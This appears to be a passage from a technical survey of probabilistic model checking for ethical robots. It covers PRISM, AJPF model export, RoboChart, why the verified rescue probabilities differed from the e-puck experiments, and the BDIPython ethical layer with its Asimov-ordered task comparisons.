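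*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to verify randomised algorithms. Such an algorithm makes its own random choices, so its designer knows the probabilities exactly. A model of a robot among people also needs probabilities for what the people do and how often the sensors fail, and someone has to estimate those.

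### Markov chains

Dennis and colleagues gave PRISM a discrete-time Markov chain. Such a chain has a finite set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each other state or staying put in one step. These probabilities add up to 1 for each state and depend only on the current state, so any history that still matters has to be part of the state.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, add a set of goal states to this definition and give equations for the probability of reaching one within a fixed number of steps. In a safety problem the "goal" states are the bad ones, for example all those in which a human is in the hole. Let T(s, t) be the probability of moving from state s to state t, and P(s, n) the probability of reaching a bad state from s within n steps. Then:

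```
P(s, 0)     = 1 if s is bad, otherwise 0
P(s, n + 1) = 1 if s is bad, otherwise
              the sum over all states t of T(s, t) × P(t, n)
```

The last line defines the danger in a state as the weighted average of the danger in the states that can follow it, with one fewer step to go.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, n disappears and the equations refer to each other. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states the standard result that the probability is 1 in a bad state, 0 in a state from which no path leads to a bad one, and the weighted average everywhere else, and that these equations have exactly one solution. The rule about 0 is needed to make the solution unique. If the robot has stopped a human for good, so the chain stays in the same state with probability 1, the weighted average gives only x = x, which every number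 satisfies. A graph search finds the states that cannot reach a bad one and sets their probability to 0 before any arithmetic begins.

### A human two squares from the hole

Suppose a human stands two squares from the hole. In each step the human advances one square with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put. The robot arrives after three steps and stops the human if the human has not yet reached the hole.

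The calculation works backwards from the robot's arrival. When no steps are left, the human has fallen if they are in the hole and is safe otherwise, which gives the top row of this table of fall probabilities.

| Steps until the robot arrives | In the hole | One square away | Two squares away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

Outside the "in the hole" column, each new entry is the average of the entry directly above it (the human stays) and the entry to the left of that one (the human advances). A human two squares away with three steps to go therefore falls with probability 1/2, the average of 1/4 and 3/4.

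Listing the executions confirms this. Three steps produce eight equally likely sequences of "advance" and "stay", and four of them contain at least two advances. For 20 steps, the list would have more than a million sequences, while the table would need only 20 new rows.

If the robot never came, the equations without a step limit would apply. From one square away, they give x = 1/2 + x/2, so x = 1. The probability from two squares away is also 1, so the human would be certain to fall eventually.

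In the PRISM language, the example looks like this:

```
dtmc

const double p = 0.5;

module human
  d : [0..2] init 2;
  [] d>0 -> p:(d'=d-1) + (1-p):(d'=d);
  [] d=0 -> (d'=0);
endmodule
```

The keyword "dtmc" announces a discrete-time Markov chain, and d is the distance to the hole. Each command has a condition before the arrow and the possible updates after it, with their probabilities. The symbol d' stands for the new value of d. The matching query is:

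```
P=? [ F<=3 d=0 ]
```

F means "eventually", so the query returns the probability that d reaches 0 within three steps, which is 0.5. *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, also describes a form that compares the probability with a limit. For example, `P<0.1 [ F<=3 d=0 ]` checks whether the chance of a fall is below 10%, and here the result is false.

The robot appears only in the query, as the step limit of 3. An engineer could instead model its arrival with a counter that stops the human's state from changing after three steps. The query would then need no step limit and would still return 0.5, but the chain would have nine reachable states instead of three.

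According to its manual, PRISM reports an error if the probabilities in a command do not add up to 1. It cannot check whether 0.5 is the right value for p. The fall probability is 3p² − 2p³, which is about 22% for p = 0.3 and 78% for p = 0.7.

### Exporting an agent program

An engineer can write a three-state model by hand, but modelling an agent program with hundreds of states this way is slow, and the model may not match the program. Dennis, Fisher and Webster automated the process in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013) and described their method in more detail in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (2018).

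In the first stage, AJPF reads the property and lists the basic statements in it, such as "agent 1 believes that it has reached its destination". It then runs the agent program through all its possible executions, numbers each state, and checks the agent's stored beliefs to mark each statement as true or false in that state. The result is a graph of numbered states with true-or-false labels, without the rest of the Java program's memory.

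AJPF normally searches this graph itself. In the two-stage method, it instead writes the graph to a file in the input language of PRISM or of SPIN, a fast model checker. The labels cover only the statements on the list, so checking a different belief later requires a new export.

A graph for PRISM also needs probabilities, which usually come from the Java environment around the agent. Dennis, Fisher and Webster wrote a Java class, Choice, that lists options and their probabilities. When the program runs normally, Choice draws a random number to pick an option. When AJPF runs the program, it intercepts the draw and creates one branch for each option. It follows the branches in turn and labels each with its option's probability. Branching on the random number itself would be impractical because the number can take 2⁶⁴ values.

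They tested the export on a simulated unmanned aircraft that should evade other aircraft but whose radar detects them only 90% of the time. Without the labels, the exported command for the radar reads roughly as follows:

```
[] state=3 -> 0.9:(state'=4) + 0.1:(state'=11);
```

A collision threatens in both state 4 and state 11, but the agent knows about it only in state 4, where it then evades. PRISM computed a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft evades whenever a collision threatens. The programmers had entered the 90% figure themselves, so this result tests the translation but adds no new information about the aircraft. AJPF on its own could check only the weaker property that the aircraft evades if it believes that a collision threatens, which holds however bad the radar is.

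### What the export costs

The 2013 paper argued that exporting makes model checking more efficient. The longer version says only that it may, and its timings support the more cautious claim. Dennis, Fisher and Webster checked six increasingly complex properties of an agent that coordinates four satellites:

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF building the graph | SPIN checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
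| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 | crashed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Exporting the graph saves almost no time for a single property, because AJPF spends nearly all of the time building the graph, but it does save time when the same graph is used for several properties. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes to check the first five properties. One export with all the labels needed for the fifth, followed by five SPIN checks, would take about 23 minutes at these speeds. For the sixth property, AJPF ran out of memory for its internal call stack while preparing the search, so exporting was the only option.

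*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) cites a much larger time difference from earlier work, in which SPIN took 65 seconds to check a property that took AJPF nine hours. An export cannot eliminate a difference that large if AJPF still has to build the graph.

The pattern with PRISM was similar. As the aircraft model grew from 16 to 408 states, the time AJPF took to generate it rose from 1 to 19 seconds, while PRISM always took 1.3 seconds, most of it fixed overhead. On the largest version, AJPF alone checked the weaker property about beliefs in 13 seconds. This was faster than exporting the model because AJPF can stop following an execution as soon as the awaited event occurs, whereas an export has to include the whole model.

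The main benefit is therefore the new kind of question. AJPF cannot compute a probability at any speed.

### Zero and 23/32

For the ethical robot in the grid world, PRISM found that human H1 never falls into the hole and that human H2 falls with probability 0.71875 (23/32). Dennis and colleagues attribute H2's high risk to the robot's first move into the far corner, which puts the hole between the robot and H2.

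H2's figure is compatible with the property AJPF had proved for H2, because that property applies only when the robot has a safe path to H2.

Both probabilities are exact for the model. PRISM takes every execution into account, so they have no sampling error, unlike a frequency from 33 laboratory runs. Most of PRISM's methods round their numbers, and PRISM's *Computation engines* describes an exact mode for cases where this matters, but rounding is not a concern here because a computer can store 23/32 exactly in binary. The humans' moves are the only random events in the model and each has probability 1/2, so the denominator should be a power of two, and 32 is 2⁵.

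The 1/2 is an assumption that Dennis and colleagues wrote into the grid program by hand. They did not measure it on the proxy humans.

The assumption that the humans move 50% of the time affects the 23/32 but not the zero. A probability of zero in a finite chain means that no sequence of moves leads to the bad state, so H1 would be just as safe in this grid if the humans moved 10% or 90% of the time. The 23/32 depends on the 50%, since H2 would never fall if the humans never moved.

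PRISM can also work without such an assumption. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes Markov decision processes, which extend Markov chains with choices that have no probabilities. PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probability over all possible ways of making the choices. If the humans' moves in the grid were such choices, H1's lowest and highest probabilities would both be 0. H2's would be 0 and 1, because H2 is safe if it stands still and certain to fall if both humans make the wrong moves. This result is harder to misread than 0.71875, but it gives almost no information about H2. A more informative result requires some knowledge of how the humans behave, and the proxy humans in the laboratory did not choose their moves by coin toss.

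### Starting from a diagram

A PRISM model can also be generated from a diagram of the robot's control software. RoboChart is a diagram language for such software. In *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM* (2021), Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues added probabilities to RoboChart and automated its translation into PRISM.

A RoboChart diagram consists mainly of state machines, with boxes for states and arrows for the transitions between them. Ye and colleagues added a junction where an arrow splits into several, each with its own probability. In their main example, a robot delivers mail to eight offices by moving between them at random. At office 1, it stays, moves to office 2 or moves to office 4, each with probability 1/3. These probabilities come from the robot's program, like the coin tosses in a randomised algorithm.

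The translation first rewrites the diagram into a form that PRISM can represent, then turns each state machine into a PRISM module. The rewriting can change the model in small ways. When the mail robot's battery runs out anywhere but at the charging station, the robot enters a state called Stuck, which has no exit. A Markov chain needs at least one transition from every state, so the tool adds a state in which the robot loops forever. Nothing visible changes, but a search for states without an exit would no longer find Stuck.

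The 2021 translation did not cover RoboChart's time limits, actions that continue while the robot is in a state, or certain kinds of communication and data. A designer had to count steps to express the requirement that the robot react within two time units.

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light to control mildew. The light harms human eyes, and the risk is greatest when someone approaches from the side while the robot is changing rows. The team drew one state machine each for the robot, the person and the system that detects people, and a fourth that passes on clock ticks to keep the others in step. They count anyone who comes within 3 m of the robot during a row change as injured.

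The generated model was larger than the team had expected, which they describe as usual for automatic translation. It includes every interaction between the state machines in PRISM's low-level commands, whereas a person writing the model by hand would probably have taken shortcuts. The tool ran 229 copies of PRISM, one for each property. The team still thought the diagram was worthwhile, because they considered the clock ticks very hard to write directly in PRISM.

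They set the probabilities for the person and the detector themselves. Someone who knows about the danger takes the last step into the 3 m zone with probability 0.3, someone less aware with probability 0.5, and someone determined to reach the robot with probability 1. An ordinary detector detects a person between 3 and 7 m away with probability 0.7 and a person further away with probability 0.4. For a high-performance detector, the probability is 0.99 in both cases. With these values, the ordinary detector reduced the risk of injury by a factor of about 10 compared with no detector, and the high-performance detector reduced it by a factor of about 100.

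The team used the results to compare designs at an early stage, which seems the right use. A better detector will presumably beat a worse one under most assumptions about people, but the factor of 100 is much less certain because it depends on 0.99 performance from a detector that nobody had yet built into the robot.

### What people still have to decide

The AJPF export takes the robot's decisions in the model directly from the program, so nobody has to describe them again. The e-puck benefited less from this than a robot with a BDI controller would, because its program had already been rewritten by hand from Python to Java. Programmers still have to write the environment, including its map, people and probabilities, and decide which beliefs to record.

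With RoboChart, the decisions come from a diagram, so engineers can analyse a robot before they have programmed it, as Adam and colleagues did. Someone later has to make sure that the software follows the diagram, for example by generating it from the same diagram, which RoboChart's tools support. Here too, a designer invents the people in the model, although a diagram probably makes it easier for a farmer or safety engineer to notice when one of them behaves implausibly.

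*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) presents a third approach, in which the programmer describes the environment inside the agent program and a tool generates the complete PRISM model from that program. While running, the agent can check this model to predict events and choose a strategy, much as the e-puck used its internal simulator. Any mistake in the model about how people behave would then affect both the robot's decisions and the verification.

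## Why the verified probabilities differed from the robot experiments

Dennis and colleagues give a separate probability of falling for each human in the grid, while the laboratory results count the proxy humans rescued in each run. Measuring the difference between the results requires converting them to the same scale.

### The same results on one scale

The conversion is simple because H1 never falls in the model. At least one human is therefore safe in every run, and the probability that both are safe is the probability that H2 is safe, 1 − 0.71875 = 0.28125. If H1 had sometimes fallen too, the two separate probabilities would not have been enough, and the team would have needed another PRISM query about both humans falling in the same run.

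| Result of a run | Grid model | Robots (33 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither human falls | 28.1% | 9% (3 runs) |
| One human falls | 71.9% | 48% (16 runs) |
| Both humans fall | 0% | 42% (14 runs) |

The model is more optimistic than the experiments. At least one human is safe in 100% of the model's runs, but in only 58% of the robots' runs. On average, 1.28 of the two humans are safe per run in the model and 0.67 in the laboratory. The model's optimism is easy to miss because H2 has a 72% chance of falling in the model, which sounds like a bad result.

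The table counts falls because "did not fall" in the model does not mean the same as "rescued" in the arena. In the arena, a proxy human drove straight at the hole unless intercepted, so it stayed out only if robot A diverted it. In the model's grid, a human moves in only half of the time steps on average, and the robot's program stops once the robot reaches its goal. Some humans have presumably not reached the hole by then, and PRISM counts them as safe although the robot did nothing for them. In the earlier example, a human two squares from the hole has a 50% chance of still being safe after three steps with no robot present.

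The model's rate of double rescues is therefore at most 28.1% and may be much lower. PRISM could compute that rate, but only with a query for the probability that each human was in danger and the robot then stopped them.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Thirty-three runs are few enough for luck to matter. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. Wilson's formula for it works well with small numbers. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the limits are:

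```
( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

A rescued at least one proxy human in 19 runs, which gives an interval of 41% to 73%. It rescued both in 3 runs, which gives an interval of 3% to 24%. The model's probabilities of 100% and 28.1% lie outside these intervals.

The 100% probability hardly needs a statistical test. According to the model, the two humans can never both fall in the same run. Both fell in 14 experimental runs, and one would have been enough to contradict the model.

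The other figure is a closer call. If neither human fell in 28.1% of runs in the long term, one would expect about nine such runs out of 33. The probability of three or fewer is:

```
P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)
  = 0.00002 + 0.00024 + 0.00150 + 0.00605
  ≈ 0.0078

where P(k) = C(33, k) × 0.28125^k × 0.71875^(33 − k)
```

C(33, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 33. The result is about 0.8%, or 1.2% counting equally unlikely results at the high end. So chance is a poor explanation here too, though a possible one.

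This calculation treats the runs as independent and equally likely to succeed, and it covers only chance variation within one arrangement of robots. The same code could have a different success rate in another arrangement. In *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016), the caption to a video of a later dilemma experiment, designed by Dieter Vanderelst, reads "our indecisive robot can save them both". One clip gives no success rate, but it illustrates why a model could not reproduce the 58% from the ethical code alone.

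### What differed between the grid and the arena

Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their cruder environment, in which the robot can reach any square in a single time step. They add that their humans behaved differently from the proxy humans, which moved steadily towards the hole with only small variations in start time and direction between runs. Their paper and Winfield's accounts of the failed runs mention other differences, but do not link them to the gap.

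| Difference | Grid model | Laboratory | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's speed | Any square in one step | At most 1.4 times the proxy humans' speed | Dennis and colleagues |
| Humans' movement | 50% chance of moving in each step | Steady | Dennis and colleagues |
| Timing | Everyone acts in the same fixed steps | Small variations in start time and direction | Dennis and colleagues |
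| Robot's first move | Always to the far corner | Gradually towards the goal | Dennis and colleagues, but only for H2's high risk |
| Dithering | Impossible during a one-step rescue | Frequent | Inferred from Winfield's account of the failures |
| Choice of action | Filter | Weighted sum | Inferred from the two designs |
| Treatment of humans | One type, with their harm added up | Danger predicted for each individual | Inferred from the two designs |

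These differences do not all push the probabilities in the same direction, and some matter only in combination.

### How fast the robot is

In 10 s, robot A could travel up to 1 m and a proxy human 0.7 m, so A was at most about 1.4 times as fast. In the grid, a human moves at most one square per step, while the robot can cross a whole row, a distance of four squares. At the real speed ratio, the robot would cover only about 1.4 squares while a steadily walking human covered one, so crossing the row would take it about 2.8 steps (4 ÷ 1.43), whatever distance a square represents.

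Bremner and colleagues gave their later ethical robot a somewhat larger speed advantage. It walked at about 0.04 m/s and the proxy human at about 0.02 m/s, which widened the range in which the robot could intercept. But the robot in the grid has at least twice that advantage whenever it crosses a full row.

The example of the human two squares from the hole shows how much this can matter. The robot again stops the human on arrival unless the human has already fallen. If the robot takes n steps to arrive and the human advances with probability 1/2 in each step, the probability that the human falls first is 1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ, since the human avoids the hole only by advancing at most once.

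| Robot arrives after | Human moves at random | Human walks steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 steps | 11/16 | 1 |

The robot's ethical rule, always to go and help, is the same in every row. Slowing the robot from one step to three raises the probability of a fall from 0 to 1/2 for the human who moves at random, and from 0 to 1 for the one who walks steadily. An engineer who saw only the probabilities might wrongly attribute the increase to a change in the ethical rule.

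These figures come from the example, so they cannot be used to correct the 0.71875 directly, but they suggest that the robot's speed alone could explain a difference as large as the observed one.

Another simplification was probably harmless. The grid's engine predicts a fall only when a human is next to the hole, which is one square wide. In the arena, A looked 10 s ahead, enough time for a proxy human to move 0.7 m towards a hole 0.6 m wide. Relative to the size of the hole, both engines therefore detected danger at roughly the same distance. The grid and the arena differed in how far the robot could travel after the warning.

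### Humans who move at random

In the grid, the humans' random pauses help the robot by giving it more time and by often putting one human in danger before the other. Each human independently has a 50% chance of moving, so exactly one moves on the first step half the time. The robot then has only one rescue to carry out, much as in the second laboratory trial, where A never failed. In the third trial, the team had tried to make both proxy humans approach the hole at the same time.

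If both humans walked steadily in the published grid, they would both step next to the hole while the robot moved to the far corner. The hole would then lie between the robot and H2, who would fall in the next step. H1 would be safe, because PRISM found no sequence of moves in which H1 falls. Exactly one human would therefore fall in every run.

With this more realistic assumption, the model's rate of runs without a fall drops from 28.1% to 0%, closer to the 9% in the laboratory. But the model would now rule out double rescues, which happened three times in the laboratory, and still rule out double falls, which happened 14 times. Small differences between runs made the double rescues possible, and the grid has no such differences once the humans walk steadily.

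Correcting one assumption can therefore make one probability more accurate without making the whole model correct. A close match between the model and the experiments would also have been weaker evidence for the model than it seemed, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The robot's first move to the far corner explains why H2 is in more danger than H1, but it probably doesn't explain the difference in the totals. If the two sides of the grid mirrored each other and the robot picked one of the two far corners at random, H1 and H2 would swap roles in half of the runs, and each would fall with a probability of about 36%. There would still be one fall in 71.9% of runs and none in 28.1%.

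### Why the grid robot cannot dither

A rescue in the grid takes one step, so the robot has already stopped the human by the time the engine chooses again. In the arena, A made several decisions during each rescue, and each refresh was an opportunity to turn around. In the illustrated run with one proxy human, about three refreshes passed between A's change of course and the interception. In the illustrated failure with two proxy humans, nine or ten refreshes passed after A had predicted danger for both and before it was too late to save either. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes another run in which A could easily have reached H2 but failed to, and both proxy humans fell.

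In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attribute the robot's indecision to its lack of memory. The engine in the grid does not remember its previous choice either, since its two rules use only the available actions and their predicted outcomes. The model by Dennis and colleagues therefore has the same problem, but the robot in the grid moves too fast for the weakness to show.

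Dithering may account for the whole difference in how often at least one human was safe. According to Winfield, A had time to complete its first rescue in the 14 runs where it rescued neither proxy human. If it had done so, it would have rescued at least one in all 33 runs, matching the model's 100%. Dithering would not explain the difference in double rescues, which also require A to reach the second human in time.

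However, making the robot keep to its first decision is not clearly better. The slides call this "just as bad" but give no data. A robot that never reconsiders might keep heading towards someone it can no longer reach. In one of the later experiments by Bremner and colleagues, the robot predicted travel times inaccurately and intercepted the proxy human from the side. The rescue still succeeded because the robot kept replanning and moving its target point. The grid contains no such errors, so it can't show the benefits or drawbacks of frequent replanning.

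### Filter or sum, individuals or a type

A's weighted sum included closeness to a proxy human in danger, so slight movements could reverse the ranking of two nearly equal rescues. The filter might not have this problem. If both humans are in danger and the robot can save only one, either rescue gives the same total for the humans (4 for a collision plus 10 for a fall) and the same score for the robot's own collision. The engine therefore passes both actions to the robot, which takes the one that brings it closer to its goal. That choice depends more on the map than on small changes in the robot's position, so a slower robot with the filter might well stay with one rescue. If so, the rewrite in Java would have fixed the dithering unintentionally.

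Dennis and colleagues did not test this. They argue that suitable weights make a sum behave like the filter, but their argument is about putting one kind of actor ahead of another and doesn't establish what happens when two rescues are equally good for the humans. It is also unclear whether the laboratory team thought of the scores as a strict filter. In his 2025 talk, Winfield describes the action chosen in the four-action table as having "the lowest combined outcome values", which fits a sum better.

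Treating the humans as one type is probably the least important difference, because A had no rule for preferring H to H2 either. Dennis and colleagues point out that a type can contain a single individual, so a programmer could put H1 ahead of H2 in the precedence order. This would give even a slow robot a consistent choice between two equally urgent rescues. It would also make the programmer decide whose life comes first, a decision Winfield's team deliberately left to ethicists.

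### What the mismatch means for the ethical logic

AJPF's proofs about the Java engine in isolation remain valid, but they concern single decisions. When saving H and saving H2 are equally good, the engine may correctly choose either at each refresh. It may choose H now and H2 half a second later, and a robot that keeps switching between them can let both people fall even though each decision is correct.

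To rule this out, an engineer would need a property that covers successive decisions, for example that the robot does not abandon a rescue it can still complete unless a better one becomes available. It is debatable whether such persistence belongs to ethics or to ordinary control.

The property about danger and a safe path extends over time, and AJPF proved it in the grid for both humans. Its natural counterpart in the arena would be that a proxy human never falls once A has predicted the danger and can still get there. The complete failures violated this counterpart. The property held in the grid because of the grid's assumptions about movement as well as the engine's ethics.

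The team changed the engine, the floor and the humans' behaviour together, and any of these could have changed the probabilities, so the mismatch does not show that the Java engine is a bad copy of the Python one. Looking back in 2019, Bremner and colleagues cite the "very different probabilistic results" as an example of the discrepancies that emerged during the verification. One lesson they draw is that accurate models are difficult to extract from ethical code that is written in Python and tightly embedded in a larger program.

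The lesson is plausible, and the change from a sum to a filter supports it. The probabilities are weaker evidence, because even a perfect copy of the Python engine could not have dithered in an environment where every rescue takes one step. The 2015 explanation, that the environment was too crude, fits the numbers better.

### Changing one assumption at a time

A series of models that differ in only one respect would show which assumption matters. The result for steadily walking humans follows from the published description, but most of the others would need a new PRISM run. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a PRISM model of a robot that visits four waypoints and measures radiation. The model treats uncertain features of the environment, such as the probability of entering a forbidden zone, as parameters, so an engineer can change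 one without changing the robot's mission logic. In the e-puck model, the humans' 50% chance of moving could similarly be one parameter, and the number of squares the robot covers per step another.

This method can miss causes that have an effect only in combination. Dithering requires a rescue that lasts for several decisions and, probably, scores that can change order. Slowing the robot but keeping the filter might produce no dithering, and using the weighted sum with a robot that crosses the grid in one step would produce none either, so the engineer might wrongly dismiss both changes. It would also help to start with a model that has all the laboratory's features and produces complete failures in roughly 42% of runs, then replace one feature at a time with its simplified version.

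The team could test the dithering explanation more easily in the laboratory by starting H2 a few seconds after H, so that A would detect one danger well before the other. If dithering caused the complete failures, they should nearly disappear. Ten runs would be enough for a fairly clear answer, because if the failure rate stayed at 42%, the probability of seeing no complete failures would be only about 0.4%. An increase in double rescues would be harder to interpret, since the delay would also give A more time.

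Testing the effect of rewriting the engine from Python to Java would require keeping the arena and the proxy humans the same and changing only the engine. Dennis and colleagues proposed something close to this as future work. Their software can connect to the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot programs, and they wanted to use this connection to let the Java engine govern physical robots. If the Java engine also rescued at least one proxy human in about 58% of runs, the rewrite would be an unlikely cause of the gap. If it rescued at least one every time, the filter would probably be the reason, and the model's 100% figure would have been correct for a reason that Dennis and colleagues had not intended.

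## Separating the ethical module from the rest of the robot program

Bremner and colleagues expected other common robot programming languages to cause the same difficulty as the e-puck's Python. When ethical code is tightly embedded in a larger program, a verifier has to decide by hand where the ethical code begins and ends, and the resulting model may be wrong. They therefore changed the robot's program instead of looking for a better way to extract models. They wrote the new ethical code as separate rules in a restricted form of Python, which a tool can automatically translate for AJPF.

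### Why embedded ethical code is hard to extract

One cause of disagreement between model checking and experiments is data shared by several parts of a program. Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil (2026), in *PastaLean*, explain that if `a` is a list, the Python statement `b = a` gives that list a second name instead of copying it, so a change made through either name appears under both. Suppose the planning code keeps a list of possible actions and the ethical code reads it under another name. If the planner removes an action, the ethical code can no longer choose it, even though the ethical code itself hasn't changed. An accurate model therefore has to include every part of the program that can change the list.

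The ethics may also exist only as numbers. In the e-puck, the human had priority over the robot only because of the weights in the robot's score. Moving such a score into a separate module does not make it easier to understand. Vanderelst and Winfield had already given a humanoid NAO robot a separate ethical layer in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), partly so that others could verify it independently. The layer still reduced each option to a single number, and how it calculated that number determined which ethical rules the robot followed.

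Numbers also make the search much larger. With two possible tasks and three distances for each, measured to the nearest centimetre up to 3 m, there are 300⁶ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁴. If the model records only which task is better on each distance, or that neither is, there are 3³ = 27 combinations.

The last cause is Python itself. Most BDI languages have a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Python has no official one, though researchers have reconstructed definitions for large parts of it. *Gradual Soundness* (2022) presents a model of Static Python, a variant with stricter rules about data types. The researchers could not prove that the model matched the language, because there was no complete definition to compare it with. Instead, they reviewed the model by hand and ran 265 of the language's 802 tests on it. The comparison also exposed a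 mistake in Static Python, which had accepted a faulty program.

### A layer with four modules

The new ethical layer receives tasks from the robot's controller and passes one of them on to be turned into motor actions. In the laboratory, a task meant walking to a particular place. The layer repeats the following steps about once a second:

1. The simulation module predicts the result of each task that the controller proposes.
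2. The decision module checks whether every one of them would leave the human too close to danger.
3. If so, the planner module proposes three places where the robot could step into the human's path, and the simulation module predicts those results too.
4. The decision module picks the best task according to its ethical rules.
5. The logging module, which Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box, records the positions, predictions, beliefs and comparisons behind the choice.

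The e-puck's controller had offered every point on a grid as an option. That works only if there are few options, and it requires changing the controller to suit the ethics. The new planner instead picks the earliest point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, then two points further along. Bremner and colleagues designed this method for their small arena and say it does not generalise well.

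The simulator is also simple. It assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within 0.5 m. It predicts the human's destination by extending the line of travel and taking the nearest object. For each task, it reports five separate values: the human's distance from danger, the robot's distances from danger and from its objective, how long the robot would wait for the human at the meeting point, and how far the robot would have to walk.

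Dennis and Fisher proposed a more general version of this arrangement. An "ethical arbiter" with explicit rules would receive evidence from several specialised components, one for each ethical concern. Separate components are needed because a simulator that can predict a collision, for example, is not much use for judging whether an action threatens someone's free will. With this design, engineers could verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher left several design questions open, such as whether the evidence should include a measure of certainty.

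### BDI rules written in Python

Bremner and colleagues wrote a Python library, BDIPython, for the decision module instead of using an existing BDI language. Few roboticists know such a language, and connecting two languages on one robot creates opportunities for mistakes. In BDIPython, a BDI agent is an ordinary Python object that the rest of the program can start and stop. It keeps its beliefs in a dictionary, Python's standard structure for looking up values by name.

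Each rule has two functions. The guard inspects the beliefs and determines whether the rule applies, and the body carries out the rule's instructions. If several guards are true, the agent executes the first of those rules in its list. The choice of task needs only two rules:

```
if the human is believed to be close to danger
   and task x beats every other task (tie-break: shorter walk):
       add the belief "x is the current task"
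```

if the human is not believed to be close to danger
   and task x beats every other task (tie-break: longer wait):
       add the belief "x is the current task"
```

The action layer reads the current task from the agent's beliefs and starts walking.

The agent selects a task only if it beats every other task in direct comparisons. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, there is no best task, so the agent selects none. A weighted sum can't produce such a cycle, because it gives each task a number and numbers always have an order. With hand-written comparisons, the programmer has to prevent cycles.

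### Comparing two tasks

The comparison follows Asimov's three laws, which Bremner and colleagues used as a familiar test case and not as a recommended code of ethics. It prefers task x to task y if one of these conditions holds:

```
x is better for the human
or they tie for the human, and x is better for the commanded objective
or they also tie on the objective, and x is better for the robot
or they tie on all three, and x has the longer wait (or the shorter walk)
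```

Each measure has a threshold for what counts as good enough. If both tasks are good enough, they tie. If only one is, it wins, and if neither is, the less bad one wins. The thresholds prevent small changes in sensor readings from changing the robot's behaviour when both tasks are good enough, but when both leave the human too close to danger, a difference of one centimetre decides between them.

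Suppose a human is walking towards a dangerous object and has told the robot to go to a safe object, B. The thresholds, taken from the trial that included the waiting rule, are 1 m from danger for both human and robot, and 0.5 m from the objective. The distances below are invented.

| Task | Human to danger | Robot to B | Robot to danger | Wait | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.8 m | – | 1.8 m |
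| Intercept early | 2.0 m | 2.3 m | 1.5 m | 5 s | 0.6 m |
| Intercept late | 1.6 m | 2.1 m | 1.1 m | 15 s | 1.0 m |

Both interceptions rank above going to B, which would leave the human 0.5 m from danger. The robot therefore disobeys the human's command in order to protect them. The two interceptions count as equally safe for the human, since 2.0 m and 1.6 m from danger are both far enough. Neither brings the robot within 0.5 m of B, so it chooses the late interception, which ends closer to B.

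If the human had given no command, the robot would skip the objective. Both interceptions keep the robot at least 1 m from danger, so they tie again and the choice depends on the last line. The robot would choose the late interception because its longer wait leaves more margin if the robot's predictions are slightly wrong. If the agent believed that the human was already close to danger, the robot would instead choose the early interception for its shorter walk, because walking further makes a NAO robot more likely to fall over.

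The example also shows how strictly the robot follows Asimov's order of obedience before self-preservation. While a command is in force, the robot's own danger matters only if both tasks bring it within 0.5 m of the objective, which can't happen often. If the late interception left the robot 10 cm from the dangerous object, the robot would still choose it because it ends 20 cm closer to B than the other task, even though neither task reaches B. It is hard to believe that anyone giving the command would want this.

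The thresholds still affect the robot's ethics. Raising the human's threshold from 1 m to 1.8 m would make the late interception unacceptable, so the robot would intercept early whatever it was commanded to do. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a reader can at least tell what each threshold does, which is much harder with a weight in a sum.

### Translating the rules for AJPF

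BDIPython lets a programmer put any Python code in a rule. The translator accepts much less:

| In the Python program | What the translator allows | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule guard | Tests of beliefs and goals, joined by "and", "or" and "not", plus comparison functions | The same logical test |
| Rule body | A plain sequence of instructions, without "if" or loops | Belief changes for instructions that add or drop beliefs, and external actions for all others |
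| Comparison function | Nested "if" statements | A logical formula |
| Tests inside those "if" statements | Any Python expression that gives true or false | A Python calculation with an unknown result |
| Simulator, planner and other code | Anything | Part of the verification environment |

The last two rows keep the model small. Take the second line of the comparison, in which the tasks tie for the human and x is better for the objective. The translator turns it into three calculations:

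not better_for_human(x, y) and not better_for_human(y, x) and better_for_objective(x, y)

The model does not represent what happens inside these calculations and contains no distances, thresholds or arithmetic. The verification environment supplies their results, and AJPF explores each possibility. For the human's danger, x can be better, y can be better, or they can tie.

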